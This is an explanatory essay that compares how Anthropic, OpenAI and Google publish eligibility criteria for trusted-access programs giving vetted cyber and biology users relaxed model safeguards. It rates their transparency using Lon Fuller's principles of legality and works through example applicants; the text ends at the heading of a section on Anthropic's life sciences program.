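# Published eligibility criteria for trusted access to frontier AI models

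## Trusted access programs and how they work

In a trusted access program, an AI developer gives vetted users a model, or relaxed safeguards on a model, that the public cannot have. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programs for people who defend computer systems and for life sciences researchers. The cybersecurity programs have tiers of access, each with its own permitted uses and admission requirements. Applicants generally have to prove who they are and describe their work before the developer decides whether to admit them.

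That decision has commercial consequences. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), described selective access as a way for the companies to sell their most capable models while keeping control of them, and as a new center of power in the security industry. A security firm without access competes against firms with better tools. It therefore matters whether admission follows published rules based on the risk of misuse or mostly reflects the developer's own view of who should have the capability.

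### Dual-use capability

A capability is dual-use when it serves both protective and harmful ends. In cybersecurity, the same work often serves both. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break in, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Defenders write exploits to check whether a flaw is real and whether a patch has fixed it, while criminals write them to steal data. A model that is good at this work helps both groups, and recent models are very good at it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure by the time Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

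Biology has the same problem in a less familiar form. Gene therapies often use a small, modified virus to carry genetic material into the body. When Anthropic launched its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, it described a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Anthropic's models outperformed specialized protein models, although the company had not trained them for the task. Drug developers want this ability, but someone trying to design a dangerous virus might want it too. However, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it is far from enough to make a weapon.

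The wording of a request rarely shows whether the sender means harm. A tester hired to attack a bank's systems and a thief who wants to rob the bank can type the same sentence. A developer that offers everyone the same version of its model must make it either strict enough to obstruct the tester or loose enough to help the thief. Vetting gives the developer information that the request lacks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) ties wider access to stronger confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether anyone has authorized the work.

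One weakness in this reasoning is that an approved account becomes worth stealing. OpenAI responded by requiring users with the increased access to use stronger login protection that a fake login page cannot defeat. So some of these programs' requirements concern account security and have little to do with the applicant's character or profession.

### From request to answer

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the clearest example of how trusted access works, because they are the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable is available to anyone under the ordinary terms, with the standard safeguards on. Mythos has more permissive safeguards and is available only to people in a trusted access program. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the current versions, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

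Safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems, first check each request to Fable for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. At the June launch, Anthropic listed three areas that they cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. In Anthropic's benchmark runs for Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 took over most of the flagged cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Opus 5 took over most of the flagged biology tasks.

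Anthropic has changed which uses its safeguards restrict. Fable 5.1 can search for software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards on Fable 5 prevented. Requests to write exploits, do penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break into a system) or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model, as do questions about research and development in the life sciences.

Anthropic also sets the classifiers to catch more than they need to. In its technical documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it chose a wider safety margin because the model has greater cyber capability, and that the classifiers would still block some benign uses. The burden on ordinary users is modest. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic expected the revised cyber safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session.

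Since Fable and Mythos share a model, the difference between their test scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding ability, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a companion test of scientific research. The safeguards affect some tasks much more than these averages suggest. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks with the fallback to Opus switched off, the model made no progress. A web developer may never notice the classifiers, but the cyber programs exist mostly for people like professional penetration testers, who run into them all day.

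### What approval changes

Once Anthropic approves an applicant, it issues what it calls a grant. The grant belongs to an organization's account, and on some products it has no effect until an administrator assigns it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that on its developer platform, the administrator attaches the grant to particular workspaces, which are subdivisions of the account, and only people working in those workspaces get the relaxed safeguards.

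*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic email that a recipient at a company called Fintable posted online, shows how narrow a grant can be. Anthropic said it would no longer block dual-use security work by default, such as basic penetration testing and bug bounty work, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The change applied to one organization ID and only to the uses the applicant had described. Anthropic still blocked ransomware development, mass data theft and work on the servers that attackers use to control hacked machines. A second account at the same company would need its own application.

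Each grant is also specific to a field. Approval for cyber work leaves the biology safeguards in place, while the biology program Anthropic planned in June would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones. "Mythos" therefore refers to more than one configuration, and a virologist and a penetration tester who both use Mythos 5.1 may have different requests refused.

OpenAI also uses a second method. In its May 2026 post, it compared how three levels of access responded to requests for exploits. The first request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or declined and offered a harmless alternative, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. The same model on an approved account wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. OpenAI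 then asked for the exploit to be run against a live website. The approved account got a plan for checking its own systems instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model for a smaller group, built the tool and broke into the test service.

That result came from how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber. The training was mainly meant to make the model more permissive on security tasks, and OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation. OpenAI relaxed a filter around the model for the middle access level, and trained the model itself to refuse less for the top level. Both changes have much the same effect for applicants, since approval determines which of their requests get a useful answer.

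Developers can also share a capability without vetting the end user's intentions. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk is greatest when someone can steer a model directly, and much lower when people receive only a fixed kind of output, such as a suggested patch. It therefore made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns findings. Customers get much of the defensive benefit without prompting the model themselves. This approach is a possible counterexample to the claim that strict admission is the only safe way to share a capability, though it does little for testers whose job is to write exploits.

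### Criteria, evidence, decisions and conditions

Discussions of "the requirements" for trusted access tend to conflate four different things. A small penetration testing firm's application to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, under the rules in effect in early December 2026, illustrates the differences.

An eligibility criterion is a condition that an applicant must meet to be admitted. Under one criterion, a small firm without an established industry credential must employ at least two testers certified in offensive security.

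An evidence requirement specifies how applicants must prove that they meet the criterion. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as the certifying body's directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Two firms with equally qualified staff could get different results if only one can link to a public listing.

Anthropic judges the application as a whole. It may admit the firm to the tier it asked for, give it a lower tier while the review continues, or give it no access. Anthropic lists its requirements in a table with rows for different applicant situations, but states that "matching a row doesn't guarantee approval".

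Conditions of use apply once a firm has access. By default, Anthropic keeps records of the firm's use of the models to look for misuse. OpenAI's terms for government users prohibit them from reselling their access.

The categories can overlap. Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they use multi-factor authentication and requires everyone who later joins the grant to meet the same standard, so the requirement is both a criterion and a condition. The distinction still matters for judging a program, because a developer can publish all its criteria and still leave the decision hard to predict, or admit people generously and then impose conditions that few can accept. For example, a hospital that is not allowed to let an outside company store its data could meet every criterion and still be unable to take part.

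### How the programs developed

The idea of controlling access to powerful AI predates trusted access programs. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that developers should let people use powerful AI systems through controlled interfaces instead of giving them the models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check the identities of customers buying very large amounts of computing power, as banks do with their clients.

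In 2025, OpenAI introduced its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which let selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company get more detailed answers in dual-use areas of biology. The models still refused anything associated with weapons. Institutions requested an application through their account representatives.

Cybersecurity followed in February 2026, when OpenAI piloted Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to PYMNTS, in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7 and OpenAI announced an expansion of its own program on April 14. Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to large companies and foundations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain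 critical software. OpenAI said it would extend its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with new tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold its model back as too dangerous for wide release with OpenAI's attempt to spread similar tools widely among verified defenders.

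Anthropic also had a more open channel, the Cyber Verification Program, which also dates from about April. In its early form, Anthropic offered it free to security professionals whose legitimate work was running into blocks. But it covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. Anthropic expanded access to Mythos by adding about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries to Glasswing. It explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it could not yet offer such a model to the public because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards.

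By June 9, Anthropic considered its safeguards ready and launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. It suspended access to both models later that month, with Mythos 5 under export controls. On June 27, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that US officials had allowed the company to restore Mythos for select organizations.

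Anthropic's two channels merged in the autumn. On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divided the program into three tiers, each including Mythos 5.1. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organizations that carry out authorized attacks, and Specialized Access covers testing of critical systems such as power grids. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new application, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page. By then, a parallel Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and by November organizations could apply to it for access to Mythos 5.2.

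OpenAI's cyber program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some of OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red adds specialized cyber models for penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Organizations with Red access need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of the specialized models.

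## What counts as a published criterion, tested on the cyber programs

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish pages about who may join their cyber programs, but Anthropic's contain much more information about how to qualify. Asking only whether the criteria are public misses this difference. Legal philosophy has more exact terms for it.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of Rex, a king who tries to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. Rex decides cases one at a time without general rules. He keeps a code secret, punishes people under rules he made afterward, and writes rules that nobody can understand. Other rules contradict each other or demand the impossible. He changes the rules so often that nobody can plan, and he ignores them when he judges cases. Fuller argued that a government that fails completely in any one of these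 ways has no legal system.

Four of the corresponding requirements are most relevant to trusted access. Promulgation means people can find the rules, and clarity means they can tell what the rules require. Constancy means the rules last long enough for people to plan around them. Congruence means officials decide cases by the rules they announced.

### Which requirements carry over to a private company

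The moral core of Fuller's argument does not apply to access programs run by companies. Fuller was writing about governments, which can punish people who disobey. He saw law as a kind of bargain in which the government tells citizens what rules it will judge them by, and citizens have reason to obey in return. Nobody owes obedience to Anthropic or OpenAI, and applicants who are refused lose nothing they already had. Companies are also mostly free to choose their customers without giving reasons.

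His practical reasons for publishing rules do apply to trusted access programs. He conceded that most people never read the law, but argued that publishing it is worthwhile even if one person in a hundred does, because others copy what well-informed people do. Publication also exposes the rules to criticism and lets outsiders notice when officials ignore them. A small testing firm deciding whether to pay for a staff certification needs to know whether the certificate will count, and a critic who suspects favoritism needs a stated rule to compare the decisions with.

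Promulgation, the requirement that rules be published, also applies to access criteria, with an exception for security. Publishing a burglary statute does little to help burglars, but publishing an admission checklist shows criminals which documents to forge. The risk depends on the kind of evidence a developer accepts. A forger who knows that a developer accepts firms listed in an accreditation body's directory still has to get into the directory, while one who knows which phrases make a reviewer trust a description of someone's work can simply use them. Developers therefore have good reason to keep their fraud signals private and much less reason to withhold the list of credentials they accept.

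The requirement that rules be clear applies to eligibility criteria almost unchanged, as does the ban on contradictory rules. Vagueness does little to stop a liar, who can give a vague answer to a vague question, and it discourages honest applicants who cannot tell whether they qualify.

Constancy also applies to access criteria, but less strictly than to a burglary law, which a legislature can leave alone for decades. Within weeks, a new model can change what a user could do with access, so a developer can reasonably revise its criteria at that pace if it warns people first.

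The congruence requirement still applies in full, but outsiders can hardly check whether it is met. Courts hear cases in public and explain their judgments, whereas admission decisions are private, and neither company's eligibility pages report how many applicants of each kind it accepted or why it rejected others. Published criteria are therefore evidence of what a developer has promised, but only weak evidence of what it does.

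Fuller doubted that agencies could use fixed rules like these to allocate television licenses or airline routes, because choosing among rivals for a scarce good involves too many shifting comparisons. Whether his doubt applies here depends on how scarce access is. If a developer can admit everyone who is safe enough, it only has to decide whether each applicant meets a threshold, and rules can settle that fairly well. If it has room for only a few, it has to rank applicants against each other, as agencies do with licenses and routes.

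In a 1965 review of Fuller's book, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that such principles only make an activity effective and do not make it good. He pointed out that poisoning has principles too. Similarly, how public an admission criterion is does not determine how well it tracks the risk of misuse. A developer could clearly announce that only its investors may apply, and this criterion would be completely public but useless as a safety measure.

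### A scale of publicity

Publicity here means how well an outsider can learn the criteria and predict the decision before applying. This section divides it into five levels.

| Level | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|
| No criteria stated | The program exists |
| Purpose stated | What kind of user or work the program is for |
| Factors named | What the developer considers, but not how much each factor counts |
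| Evidence listed | Which documents or records to submit |
| Decision rule stated | Which combination of evidence leads to admission |

Published criteria amount to a decision rule when two strangers using them to judge the same application would reach the same answer. Few selective institutions publish criteria that precise. The scale measures only how much a developer has disclosed, not how hard it is to get access. A program could publish a full decision rule that almost nobody can satisfy, or name no criteria and admit nearly everyone.

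One program can fall at several levels, because developers often explain the criteria for one tier or type of applicant better than for another. They also tend to disclose necessary conditions more readily than sufficient ones. A 17-year-old who reads "Applicants must be at least 18" knows they will be refused, but a 30-year-old still has almost no idea whether they will be approved. Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish consists of necessary conditions like this, so applicants can often predict a refusal with confidence but an approval only roughly.

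### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2 to all three tiers, which differ in the work they permit and in how much an applicant has to prove.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, offensive tools, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
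| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations on an Enterprise or API plan | Organizations on an Enterprise or API plan |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations; one person for an individual grant | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; seven-day API keys; company-domain accounts; company-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

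On December 15, 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model). On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts toward an organization's user cap, and an organization that exceeds it loses the relaxed safeguards in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

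Defense Access requires no professional credential. Organizations verify their legal identity, while individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Both then describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic does not explain what would make a description inadequate, so this tier is classified as "factors named" for the part of the decision that involves judgment.

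Anthropic is much more specific about Red Team Access, and sorts applicants into four situations. An in-house red team, meaning employees who attack their own company's systems to test them, needs the most paperwork. It must prove that the company has a security program, for instance with a current certificate under the ISO 27001 information security standard or a paid bug bounty program at least 12 months old. It must also give the team's name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. To show that the team is competent, it can submit offensive security certifications, public research or a redacted report of an internal test. Companies that run critical infrastructure may cite a security obligation in their sector as proof of the program, but must also supply a listing in their sector's registry.

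A cybersecurity or testing firm may need only one of four credentials, held in its own name. It can have an accreditation such as CREST, or full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. It can instead be a body that assigns numbers in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws, or have a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw.

A smaller firm with none of these instead needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two certified testers, and a redacted work document or client reference from the past 12 months. Government red teams provide the same details as in-house teams about the team, its authorization and its competence, but they do not have to prove that the wider organization has a security program.

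This is a clear case of "evidence listed". In effect, Anthropic relies on the judgments of bodies that have already examined the applicant, which makes decisions more predictable and forgery harder. It also favors people with a track record. The alternatives reduce that bias somewhat, since applicants without certificates or accreditation can instead cite conference talks or a security flaw they found.

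The list is not a decision rule because, as mentioned earlier, a match does not guarantee approval. That caveat is sensible, since a firm could hold a valid accreditation and still have a history of reckless testing. But Anthropic does not tell applicants what would lead it to reject a complete application. An October version of the page gave some indication by listing considerations such as a country's legal environment and whether an organization mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The current version omits those considerations, so a contractor with many police clients would not learn from it that those clients might count against its application.

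Specialized Access is less transparent and belongs at "factors named". Applicants have to show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank transfer networks, and describe the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic says that operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, but it does not list the documents it accepts. It reviews each application with the US government.

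The criteria are mostly clear. Anthropic does not define a "recent" CVE credit, although it specifies 12 months for a small firm's client reference. Its instructions about API keys are more awkward. Red Team applicants must attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but once approved, they must turn keys off in the workspaces that have the access. A firm could answer the application truthfully and later discover that it has to rebuild how its tools connect.

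Some of Anthropic's procedural rules reduce the time applicants lose if they guess wrong about eligibility. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Applicants can expect an email with a decision or a request for more information, but Anthropic does not promise to explain a refusal, so those rejected may not know what to change.

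### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI varies the effect of each Daybreak tier by model.

| | Effect on general models | Specialized cyber models | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | None | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models | None | Organizations and individuals |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on newer models as well, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Organizations |
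| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Same as Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | Organizations that already have Red |

Blue has no effect on OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models. For three slightly older models, including GPT-6 Astra, it reduces refusals only for users in organizations approved for Red, so independent researchers benefit less from it. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes its most capable model, although with stricter safeguards than the higher tiers.

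OpenAI compared its tiers when it introduced them in August by testing how often models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or combining several flaws into one attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. The test consists of work that Blue was never meant to cover, so it understates what Blue does for malware analysis or incident response. But it shows that admission to Red is the decision that matters for people who write exploits.

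OpenAI is vaguest about that decision. Its main page lists four factors it considers for any Daybreak access: identity and trust verification, risk considerations, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. It does not say how much each factor counts or which documents would demonstrate it. "Risk considerations" could cover almost anything. The ecosystem factor is clearer, but it concerns how much good applicants might do, not how safe they are, so a careful company that protects only its own network might do badly on it.

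The two "requirements to join" in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* are that applicants fill in the form accurately and completely, and that they are willing to answer further questions before and after they get access. Every honest applicant can satisfy these procedural rules, so they don't help predict which honest applicants OpenAI will accept. An earlier Swedish-language copy of the form shows that OpenAI then collected details about the organization and its contact person, its relationship with OpenAI, and how it planned to benefit from the program. Applicants also had to attest that their answers were true, and a false answer counted as a serious breach of contract.

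After the form, Persona, a verification company, checks the business's identity. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI then runs internal "eligibility and suitability checks" and tells the organization whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. OpenAI does not explain these checks. The guide does say that eligibility for Blue does not imply eligibility for Red, and that organizations must enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red. These technical conditions are useful, but a company can meet them without knowing whether it will be accepted.

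Access to GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, is even more selective. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that it would go at first to a small number of approved customers. In its onboarding guide, OpenAI says that organizations connecting through the API must by default restrict access to listed network addresses, but not what distinguishes an organization that gets this model from any other Red customer. With so few places, OpenAI may be ranking applicants rather than applying a threshold, and Fuller thought fixed rules worked worst in that situation.

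The individual route to Blue is far more concrete. OpenAI requires a paid plan, a set of stricter login settings called Advanced Account Security, and a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. It names two models of key that do not qualify. Applicants must also pass an identity check and be at least 18. All of these conditions are necessary, but OpenAI warns that meeting them does not guarantee approval. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind the result.

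Daybreak as a whole therefore counts as "factors named", though it sets detailed entry conditions for individuals. OpenAI set itself a higher standard in April. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it promised to use "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as identity verification, to avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access for legitimate use. The company wanted to rely less on manual decisions over time, and doubted that it was practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

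The individual route partly fulfills that promise, since whether someone owns a qualifying key is objective. The organizational route fulfills much less of it, because a business check can objectively establish that a company exists, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what makes an existing company "suitable". The April post said that more permissive models would need tighter controls, which may justify strict criteria for Red but does not explain why OpenAI has not published them.

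OpenAI states that buying its services or signing a contract does not by itself guarantee Daybreak access. This leaves open whether an existing commercial relationship helps.

### A power utility's red team

Consider a North American electric utility with eight employees who test its defenses. Some of them hold recognized certifications.

The utility can assemble nearly all of its application for Red Team Access at Anthropic in advance. It needs an Enterprise or API account. It could cite the mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American grid as proof of a security program, and use the public registry of the body that enforces them for the registry listing. Anthropic gives no examples of either, so this reading is likely but not certain. The certificates meet the competence requirement, and eight people is well under the cap of 75. If the utility has the required security controls,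 it can be fairly confident of approval, subject to Anthropic's general warning.

Choosing a tier is harder. Anthropic names power grids as an example of what Specialized Access is for, which suggests the team should apply for it. But it also says that most critical infrastructure organizations working on defense do not need it. The most natural interpretation is that testing office computers and billing systems requires Red Team Access, while attacking grid control equipment requires Specialized Access. If so, the utility would have to describe what it cannot do in the Red Team tier before ever using that tier. It can work from Anthropic's descriptions, but a team that had already been blocked could make a much better case.

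A wrong choice does little harm here, since the utility can use any lower tier it qualifies for during the review. The utility cannot predict the result of the higher-tier review, or when it will arrive, because Anthropic sets no target time.

At OpenAI, an administrator submits the application and the utility goes through the business check. Its work matches OpenAI's description of Red, which covers advanced, authorized security assessments. It knows it will have to enforce single sign-on. The team's work protects the electricity supply, but its findings stay inside the company, and OpenAI does not say whether such work counts as strengthening the broader ecosystem. The utility could reasonably hope for Blue, which OpenAI recommends as a starting point for most security teams, but it has no basis for estimating its chances of Red, let alone GPT-6 Cyber.

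Ownership might matter too. The first question on OpenAI's form is whether the applicant is a government entity or is working directly for one, and governments have a separate route. A city-owned utility would probably answer yes and a privately owned one no, so the two could enter through different routes even if they do identical work. The terms attached to the Swedish copy of the form limited government access to defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or "government-validated protected infrastructure".

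### A two-person testing firm

Two experienced testers left a large consultancy 18 months ago to start their own firm. Neither has paid for an accreditation in the firm's name.

At Anthropic, a single CVE credit for a flaw the firm found meets the evidence requirement for an established testing firm. The credit has to be in the firm's own name, so one that names only a founder, perhaps for work at a previous employer, might not count. Because this criterion is published, a firm that reads it early can ask for credit under its own name when it reports its next flaw.

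Without a credit, the firm needs all four items on the list for smaller firms. Its registration is old enough, and writing a public description of its services takes an afternoon. It must have two certified testers, so both founders need certificates. For the fourth item, they can redact a recent client report. They also have to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and outbound network controls, which are routine at a bank but a burden for two people.

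Even then, approval would not cover the firm's main business. By default, Anthropic permits work only on an organization's own systems and requires separate approval for client testing and for each additional service. The firm can see this before it applies. If it doesn't get Red Team Access, it may still get Defense Access, which has no credential requirement.

The firm has a more basic problem with OpenAI's pages, because it cannot easily tell whether its work is permitted at all. On the main page, OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization, which a penetration testing contract provides. But in the onboarding guide, OpenAI restricts access to internal security work, excludes "externally offered security services", and directs anyone with externally facing workflows to a separate partner program. A founder who read only one of these pages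 would probably decide whether to apply based on which one it was.

The two statements can be reconciled. OpenAI may mean that the firm's own staff can use Daybreak on a client's systems as long as the client never uses the model. Or it may mean that paid testing belongs in the partner program and that the permission covers work such as bug bounties. Whether the program is useful to the firm depends on which reading is right, and the founders would have to ask OpenAI. In Fuller's terms, this is a failure of clarity. It is more damaging than Anthropic's muddle over API keys because it concerns who the program is for.

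If client work is eligible, the firm still faces the same unexplained suitability checks as the utility. OpenAI does not publish a minimum size, a minimum age or a list of accepted certificates for businesses. A flexible reviewer might be convinced by the founders' expertise without any of the formal records that Anthropic asks for. The firm might equally lose to a larger one on "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An applicant with few credentials could sensibly prefer OpenAI's vague criteria to Anthropic's list, but could not know which gave it the better chance.

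### An independent bug hunter

The third applicant is an adult who works alone and has a good public record on a bug bounty site.

Anthropic lists bug hunters among the intended users of Defense Access. It treats independent bounty work within a program's rules as internal use, so the hunter needs no second approval. Applying requires a paid plan, a photo ID and a description of the work, and the hunter can expect an answer in about two days. A link to a public bounty profile may help. Approval seems likely, but individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers, however skilled they are.

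The hunter can predict admission fairly well but not whether the access will cover the most valuable part of the job. Companies often want proof that a flaw is real before they pay, and the usual proof is a small working exploit. Anthropic puts "vulnerability triage and validation" in Defense Access and "exploit development" in Red Team Access, but it does not say where a proof of concept stops being validation and becomes exploit development.

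OpenAI mentions that some individuals may have Red as an exception to its organizations-only rule, but it offers no way to apply for an exception and doesn't explain how to get one. For individuals, Red therefore ranks lowest on the publicity scale.

For Blue, the hunter can follow a precise checklist but may buy a subscription and a hardware key and still fail. This is because OpenAI checks the plan and account security before it lets the applicant start identity verification. OpenAI also says that Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, but its troubleshooting guide doesn't list them, so the hunter can't use the guide to rule out a regional restriction before ordering a key.

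The benefits depend on the task and the model. Blue can help a bounty hunter with an exploit for a published flaw, like the React one described earlier, to confirm that a target is vulnerable. Blue made almost no difference on the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test, so a hunter who specializes in difficult exploit chains could complete every step, be approved and notice little change.

### What Google publishes

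Google has moved up the scale since July. When it announced the restricted model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber that month, it had published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). On September 2 it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives selected partners a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, along with a tool that finds and repairs flaws. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists three priorities for early access: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others depend on. The program had more than 650 partners.

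Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page says that Google runs background checks on organizations' security history and record of ethical operations. It invites applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team and promises a response to eligible partners who "meet our criteria", but does not list the criteria. Google does specify conditions of use. Partners must use phishing-resistant login, restrict the model to internal security teams, and track which employees have access and how they use it. They may not share or resell it.

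Fairwind is at the lower end of "factors named". Applicants know which sectors Google favors and roughly what its background check examines, but not what evidence to bring or what record would disqualify them. The power utility belongs to a priority group and has good reason to apply. The two-person firm doesn't belong to any priority group, although Flynn also mentioned cybersecurity partners in general terms. Google describes no route for individuals, so the bug hunter would have to use the publicly available models, which any Google Cloud customer can use with the same repair tool.

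## Criteria for biology and biosecurity researchers

OpenAI has three routes for biologists who want fewer restrictions or stronger models, and Anthropic has one. All four are designed for organizations, so a biologist without an institution has almost nowhere to apply. In contrast, individuals can apply to the lowest cyber tier at either company.

### OpenAI's three routes

The oldest route is OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, the 2025 scheme for institutions with service agreements. OpenAI considers "a range of governance and safety indicators", including an institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the models. It does not say what would make the controls adequate, and a lab that is not yet a customer cannot see the application questions. The program barely qualifies as "factors named" on the publicity scale.

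Unlike Daybreak, the program formally requires applicants to have an existing commercial relationship with OpenAI. A contract lets OpenAI hold a known customer to agreed terms, but it is weak evidence of biosafety, since a consulting firm could easily have one and a well-run containment lab might not.

OpenAI dropped that condition in its later program. Organizations can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* without being customers, and the company's standard services agreement then covers them. OpenAI sets four requirements:

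- an accurate and complete application
- a verifiable identity and affiliation, and authority to apply for the organization
- a biology research purpose consistent with the institution's mission
- willingness to provide more information before approval and throughout the access period

The first and last requirements are procedural and closely resemble the two for Daybreak. The mission requirement is a better guide to who will get in, because an outsider can apply it. A cancer institute that wants help with tumor genetics would meet it, but a trucking company that wants help with virology would not. However, it mostly tests whether an applicant's story is plausible, so someone who registers a company with "vaccine research" as its stated purpose would also meet it.

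The approved uses range from vaccine development and genomics to regulatory work, supervised teaching and checks on life sciences investments. Each customer may use its access only for the activities described in its approved application.

OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. Customers must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected misuse or unauthorized access. These duties apply after admission, but applicants accept them on the form, so they also act as eligibility criteria. OpenAI tells applicants to check the statements that apply but does not say whether leaving one unchecked leads to rejection.

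This program also belongs at the "factors named" level, but well above the older program. A university's lawyers can learn from the terms what the institution would have to promise, but not which documents would convince OpenAI that the research purpose is genuine.

Approval covers OpenAI's mainline models. The company directs organizations that need its most capable biology models to a separate application for GPT-Rosalind. On the biology form, OpenAI says only that this route is for "frontier life sciences research", which counts as "purpose stated". As with Daybreak, OpenAI publishes more about the lower level of access than the higher one.

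### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

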